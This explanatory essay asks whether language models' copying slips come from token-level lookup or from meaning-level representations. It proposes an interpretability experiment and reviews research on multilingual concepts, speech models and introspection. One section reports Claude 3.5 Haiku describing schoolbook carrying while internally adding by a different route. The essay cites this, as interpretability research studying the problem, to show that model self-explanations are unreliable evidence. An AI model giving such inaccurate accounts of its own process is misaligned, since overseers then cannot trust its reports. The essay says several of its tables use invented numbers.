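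An undamaged model that makes one mistake in a long copy is more like a healthy person who makes a slip. The nearest human task would be copying a page by hand or on a keyboard. A person doing this usually reads a few words, looks away and writes them from memory, so they may keep the meaning but change the wording. But a model with the whole text in its context can access the source again before producing each token.

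## What evidence separates a slip of meaning from a slip of wording

When a model miscopies a word, the wrong word is often the only evidence the user has. Some wrong words would be more informative than others, because the two accounts predict different ones. The table shows the predictions for several ways of miscopying "in quotation marks".

| Wrong version | Relation to the original | Token-level account | Meaning-level account |
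|---|---|---|---|
| "in speech marks" | Synonym | Uncommon, unless similar texts often use the phrase | The most likely error |
| "in brackets" | Same category | Possible, because the phrases occur in similar places | Likely if the representation is vague |
| "in rotation marks" | Alike only in form | Possible if the model links words with similar spellings | Very unlikely |
| "in full" | Probably a more frequent phrase | Likely if copying is weak | Unlikely |
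| "in italics" | From elsewhere in the text | Likely, because it also follows "in" | Possible if the model retrieves the wrong meaning |
| "in question marks" | Same category and similar form | Likely | Possible if the representation is vague |

The first row shows the clearest difference. A model that retrieved the right meaning and then reworded it should produce a synonym. "Question marks" names a different kind of punctuation, and anyone who followed the miscopied rule would format titles wrongly. The meaning-level account therefore works only if the representation was coarse or noisy.

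If the model represents "quotation marks" coarsely, as "some kind of punctuation mark", other marks would fit just as well, so "question marks" should be only one of several errors over many slips. A noisy representation starts out accurate but shifts at random towards its neighbours. Phrases such as "speech marks" are probably the closest neighbours, so they should be more common errors than "question marks". If nearly every slip on this phrase were "question marks", neither a coarse nor a noisy representation would be enough to explain it, and spelling or frequency would also have to play a part.

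"Italics" is a poor test because it appears elsewhere in the sentence and also names a way to mark titles, so either the nearby wording or the related meaning could have caused the slip. To separate the two influences, a researcher would have to replace it with an unrelated word at that spot in the sentence.

### How much one error can tell us

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a single error should change our minds:

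new odds = old odds × (chance of this error on the token-level account / chance of it on the meaning-level account)

The percentages in the next table are invented. They show how often each kind of error might occur among near-miss substitutions. The last column gives the percentages if both routes contribute to the slip.

| Kind of error | Token-level | Meaning-level | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
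| Synonym | 5 | 40 | 15 |
| Same category only | 15 | 25 | 15 |
| Form only | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| Same category and similar form | 30 | 20 | 45 |
| Frequent phrase or phrase from elsewhere | 30 | 10 | 15 |

Suppose the token-level and meaning-level accounts start out equally likely, and we ignore the last column. "Question marks" belongs in the fourth row, so we multiply the odds of the token-level account by 30/20, or 1.5. Its probability rises only from 50% to 60%, so the evidence for it is weak. "Speech marks" would have multiplied those odds by 5/40, raising the probability of the meaning-level account to 89%.

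If we include the third account and start each one at a probability of one third, the error "question marks" puts the token-level account at 32%, the meaning-level account at 21% and the combined account at 47%. The error slightly favours the combined account, but only because, in the invented numbers, two routes together produce more mixed errors than either does alone.

To separate the two accounts, we need errors that they predict at very different rates, and measurements from inside the model. More errors of the same kind don't necessarily help, because their weight depends on the estimated rates. At rates of 30% and 20%, ten independent mixed errors would multiply the odds by about 58 (1.5 to the tenth power). If the true rate were 25% on both accounts, the same ten errors wouldn't favor either one. Having the model copy one sentence ten times also wouldn't give independent errors, since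 a model that always picks its top choice will normally repeat the same mistake.

### An experiment on an open model

Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would distinguish between the accounts, but the tools for it exist. Llama-2-7b would be a good model to start with because Feucht and colleagues have already identified its token and concept induction heads.

The first step is to choose rival words that isolate each kind of resemblance. Take the sentence "The harbour master sent a fast ship to meet the convoy." The word "fast" could have these rivals:

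| Rival | Resemblance to "fast" |
|---|---|
| "quick" | Same meaning, similar usage |
| "slow" | Opposite meaning, similar usage |
| "vast" | Similar spelling |
| "pale" | None of these |

Synonyms nearly always share usage as well as meaning, so testing for meaning requires comparing rival words. If the source word is "fast", then "quick" and "slow" differ mainly in how closely they match it in meaning, "slow" and "pale" in usage, and "vast" and "pale" in spelling. The experiment would need a few hundred such sets, with rivals that are equally common on average. About half of the source words should be ones that the tokenizer splits, because the two kinds of attention head are harder to tell apart when a word is a single token.

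#### Controlling for expectation and context

Some rivals fit the sentence better than others whatever the source says. To control for this, researchers can give the model the beginning of the copy without the source passage and record the logit of every rival. They then add the source passage and measure the change:

lift = logit with the source − logit without the source

As with logits, only the differences between lifts count. Here is an invented result:

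| Word | Without the source | With the source | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| "quick" | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| "slow" | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| "vast" | 5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| "pale" | 4 | 4 | 0 |

In this case, having "fast" in the source raises the logit of its synonym by 2 more than that of its opposite, "slow", so usage alone doesn't explain the effect. "Slow" started with the higher logit, so a researcher who looked only at the final scores would have underestimated the difference.

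The test should also use three versions of the passage. In the first, no related but wrong word appears anywhere in the context. In the second, one appears earlier after the same words, as in "sent a slow ship". In the third, it appears earlier after different words. If the wrong word becomes more likely only in the second version, the cause is probably token induction heads that attended to the wrong place.

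#### Measuring every word

Slips may be too rare to study by waiting for them to occur. If a model slips once in 10,000 words, collecting 500 examples would take five million words of copying. A quicker method is to feed the model the correct copy, word by word, and record the source margin and the strongest rival at each position. This provides a measurement for every word, including those the model would have copied correctly.

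The researchers would still need to check some real slips to see whether the wrong words resemble the strongest rivals at positions with small margins. If they don't, the margins are measuring something else.

#### Disabling and repairing each route

Next, the researchers would disable 4, 8, 16 and 32 of the token heads, then the same numbers of concept heads, then of random heads. Disabling fewer heads should produce errors closer to an ordinary slip than disabling 32 did, which led to paraphrases.

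The most informative test starts at a position where the model wrote the wrong word. The researchers vary the instruction slightly until the model copies the same passage correctly. They then insert the token heads' output from the correct run into the run with the slip to see what changes, and repeat the test with the concept heads.

The researchers have to measure the scores of "fast" and "quick" separately, each relative to a control word such as "pale". Checking only whether the slip disappears isn't enough, because strengthening the token heads would raise the score of "fast" and could repair the error even if the concept heads had supplied "quick". If the patch raises "fast", the patched heads had been giving the source word too little support, and if it lowers "quick", they had been supporting the wrong word.

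In a final test, the researchers replace "fast" in the source with the French "rapide" and record the output of the concept heads just before the model translates the word. They then patch that output into a run in which the model copies the English text. If the patched output supports "fast" nearly as well as the original output did, the heads were carrying something the two languages share.

| Result | What it favours |
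|---|---|
| The source raises "quick" much more than "slow" | Meaning-level account |
| The source raises "quick" and "slow" about equally | Token-level account, through usage |
| The source raises "vast" more than "pale" | A contribution from spelling |
| A rival gains only when it appears earlier after the same words | Token-level account, through a wrong lookup |
| Repairing only the token heads lowers the wrong word | Token-level account |
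| Repairing only the concept heads lowers the wrong word | Meaning-level account |
| Repairing either kind lowers the wrong word | Both at once |

The second row is the weakest evidence, because a coarse representation such as "speed" would also make both words more likely. We would need the patching results to distinguish the two explanations. If neither repair affected the wrong word, it probably came from the model's general expectation, which the model failed to override.

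### Evidence that models represent meaning

The meaning-level account depends on models having a representation that stays much the same when the wording changes. Several teams have found good evidence for such a representation by studying translation, where shared meaning is easiest to separate from shared spelling.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, gave Llama 2 7B two prompts, one to translate the German word for "book" into Italian and one to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the internal values at the end of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. When they did this in the early layers, the model still wrote "lemon" in Chinese. In roughly layers 12 to 16, it wrote "lemon" in Italian, and in later layers, it wrote "book" in Italian. The model apparently determines the output language before the word's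 meaning.

This result has two possible explanations. The model may store meaning and language as separate parts, or it may have a German "book" and a French "book" that it has to translate pair by pair. Dumas and colleagues tested this by averaging the internal values for "book" over prompts in several languages. If the parts are separate, the average is

average = meaning part + average of the language parts

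and the meaning survives. If they are entangled, the average should be a muddle. The model translated the average into Chinese even better than it translated the values from a single prompt. Averaging over prompts that all used the same two languages didn't bring this improvement, so the gain doesn't come simply from having more examples. The result held in five other models, including one with 70 billion parameters. The researchers used only simple concepts, though, and "quotation marks" is less simple than "lemon".

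In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by approximating part of it with a more readable model built from "features", units that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were among the most influential in all three.

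The researchers also replaced the model's features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym in whichever language it was using. To do this, they had to make the new features six times as strong as normal. On longer texts, translations shared the most features in the middle layers and the fewest in the first and last layers, where the model deals with particular words. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found a similar shared space in the middle layers, regardless of how much of the training text was in English.

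Anthropic describes the overlap between languages in Claude as "a degree of conceptual universality", although the shared features were more strongly connected to English output words than to words in other languages.

Lindsey and colleagues' method takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain how they arise. They note that it therefore misses an important step in their own example, from "opposite" to "large", which seems to work by changing where attention heads attend. This limitation matters for copying because a study of "question marks" by the same method could miss the step in which a head attended to the wrong phrase.

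### Present in the model but not the cause

None of these experiments involved a copying error. They show that models have representations of meaning and can use them to translate or to find a word's opposite. Such a representation could be active while a model copies text without affecting the words it produces.

Gurnee and colleagues give clear examples of this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study mainly of Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token in the vocabulary, their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in the model's internal values. Adding a little of that direction makes the model more likely, on average over a thousand texts, to write the token now or later. The researchers check which directions are strong at a given moment to get a list of words the model is disposed to write.

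In one test, researchers told the model to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", the lens's strongest word in the middle layers was "orange", but "orange" did not show up in the model's predictions for the next token. In the last few layers, the lens showed the rest of "crookedly". A concept can evidently be active while a model copies text without appearing in the copy.

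In another test, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the lens showed "Spanish" whatever the task. The researchers then swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French", which changed only some of the answers. The model now said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

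Copying may not depend on these representations. After Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest directions at every position across many layers, the model could still answer questions by picking out a passage from a given text almost as well as before, a task fairly close to copying. Its translations and sonnets fell well below those of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

This counts somewhat against the meaning-level account, but the evidence is indirect. The answers in such a test are usually short. The researchers also left alone any token that was among the model's ten most likely next words, so they wouldn't have removed "quotation" when the model was about to write it. The directions account for less than a tenth of the variation in the internal values, so concept heads may carry meaning in a form the lens doesn't detect.

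Another of their results shows where a rival word might come from. After the model had read only the word "shark", the lens showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". Reading "quotation" might activate "question" in the same way, although the researchers didn't test whether such words ever enter a copy.

The lens can't settle that question for our example without changes. It has one direction for each token, so a phrase such as "quotation marks" shows up as separate words. If "quotation", "question" and "marks" were all active, we couldn't tell whether the model was representing "quotation marks" or "question marks". Neuronpedia has such readings for open models, so researchers could at least check whether "question" tends to become active before a slip. They would then have to remove that activation and see whether the slip disappears.

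### Could usage alone produce a synonym?

A sceptic can object that even a synonym wouldn't show that the model represents meaning. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known statement of this view in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), which argues that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning. They define form as the observable marks and sounds, and meaning as the relation between those forms and what people intend to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language.

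Their main argument is a thought experiment in which two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns so well that it can cut in and answer in place of one of them. It can handle small talk, but when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never connected the word "stick" or "bear" with anything in the world.

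Such an octopus could still replace "quotation marks" with "speech marks" just by noticing that the two phrases occur in the same places. On this view, patterns of usage are enough to explain synonyms in a copy, and we don't have to assume any concepts.

The first reply is that usage doesn't pick out synonyms very well. Opposites such as "fast" and "slow" occur in much the same places, as do the names of different punctuation marks. A model that chose words only by a simple measure of shared contexts should produce opposites and other words from the same category about as readily as synonyms. This is why the comparison between "quick" and "slow" matters so much in the proposed experiment. However, a more sophisticated measure could tell "fast" from "slow", since people write "fast, even reckless" but rarely "slow, even reckless".

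A second reply questions the definition. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, and that a model can learn those relations from text. For example, someone who has never seen a quark can still know a lot about what "quark" means.

Bender and Koller's argument is also weaker for this phrase than for sticks and bears, because quotation marks are part of written text. They appear around speech and titles millions of times in training data, along with sentences that call them "quotation marks" and rules for using them. A model is therefore trained on both the name and the thing named, which gives it the connection that the octopus lacks. The same is true of question marks.

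The translation experiments are harder for the sceptic to explain, because the Chinese and Italian words for "book" rarely appear near the same words. But a model could still connect the two languages through usage, because the words near "book" in one language correspond to those near it in the other, and some training texts contain translations. The sceptic can then call the shared representation a summary of usage in many languages.

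The two sides may then agree about how the model works and disagree only about the word "meaning". To explain a slip, we have to find out whether a representation shared by synonyms and translations helped select the wrong word. Either side could accept the answer, so we don't have to settle their dispute.

### Synonyms in speech recognition

In *Speech Meets ELF*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) claim that some wrong words do reveal meaning directly. They built a different kind of model, which turns recorded speech into text. It sometimes wrote "irrespective" for "regardless", "commenced" for "begun" or "recalled" for "remembered". Li and colleagues conclude that an exact synonym that looks and sounds so unlike the original "can only arise if the model has committed to the meaning".

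They are right that mishearing can't explain "irrespective", but their conclusion leaves out usage. Both "regardless" and "irrespective" fit in the phrase "remain divine regardless of opinion", so a system that had recognized the rest of the sentence could fill the gap using learned patterns of English. This is a realistic possibility, since Li and colleagues had to develop a special training method to stop the system from relying on the surrounding text instead of the audio.

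One study compared a system's internal representation of a sentence with representations of the correct text and of the text the system actually wrote. In 100 badly garbled sentences, the similarity was 0.545 to the correct text and 0.656 to the system's own version. In accurate sentences, the two were almost equal. So in the garbled sentences, the representation had moved away from the correct text before the system turned it into words. The study didn't report the same measurement for synonyms, so it doesn't show whether those substitutions begin the same way. Words with similar usage may well be close together in the representations it measured, because these come from a model trained on text.

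The system made 4,094 substitutions in the recognition test. About 70% were damaged forms such as "recoild" for "recoiled", which leaves roughly 1,200 others. The paper also doesn't report how many of those were synonyms.

The speech system is a diffusion model. It starts with random noise in place of a whole sentence, refines it over 128 steps in a continuous space, and turns it into tokens only at the end, so a small error in the representation can easily produce a neighbouring word. A standard language model picks a token at every step, and its attention heads can copy the exact token from the source. The speech system should therefore substitute synonyms more often, even if both models represent meaning equally well.

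Even a system that works in a continuous space, with no tokens until the last step, mostly made errors of form, including misspellings. Spelling can therefore leave traces in a continuous representation too, so a wrong word that resembles the source word only in spelling would be weaker evidence for the token-level account than it first appears.

### Asking the model to explain its slip

A model's explanation of its own slip is not reliable evidence of the cause, because a model can describe a process it didn't use. When asked why it wrote "question marks", it will usually give a sensible answer, perhaps that it confused two similar terms for punctuation. That answer would fit the meaning-level account even if the slip had another cause.

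In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. One set of features inside the model estimated the sum at about 92, while another computed that it must end in 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. The model combined the two results. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, its explanation was that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught at school.

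They suggest that the model learns to add separately from how it learns to explain addition. Training shapes whatever internal process gives the right sum, while the explanations imitate those that people have written. A model's account of its own copying error would have the same weakness, since the training texts contain many people explaining that they mixed up two words and none describing a small source margin.

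The model also has both versions of the sentence in its context when it answers, so it can compare "quotation" with "question" and identify what they have in common, as a reader could. A good explanation of the resemblance therefore doesn't show that the model has any information about how it produced the wrong word.

#### What models can report about themselves

Later work suggests that models have some access to their internal states. Gurnee and colleagues told a model that they might have planted a thought in it and asked what it noticed. While it read the question, they added the direction for a word such as "lightning" to its internal values. The model named the planted word in 54% of trials. When they disabled a small group of attention heads that carry such information between positions, the rate fell to 9%, so the reports depended on the internal values.

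This is still far from being able to explain a slip, because the model reported which concept was present but not how the concept affected its words. The reports also relied almost entirely on the small part of the internal values that the lens can read, and routine text continuation mostly doesn't depend on that part. If copying mostly doesn't depend on it either, the cause of a slip may be in a part the model can't report on.

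The method can also produce false reports. When the researchers planted no thought but began the model's answer with a claim to have detected one, the model was most likely to name "elephant". That word was already active while the model read the question, so the answer had some basis.

People have similar trouble explaining themselves. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache compare the arithmetic result to experiments on "choice blindness". In the best-known of these, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Many didn't notice the switch and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

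Researchers could give a language model the same kind of test by changing "quotation" to "question" in a correct copy and presenting the result to the model as its own work. If the model explained this planted error as confidently as a real one, its explanations would be worthless as evidence about the cause. They would deserve more attention if the model could reliably tell planted errors from its own, although it might simply have noticed which words were unlikely.

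A model's explanation can still suggest something to check. If the explanation is that "question marks" came from an earlier message, the user can search the conversation for the phrase.
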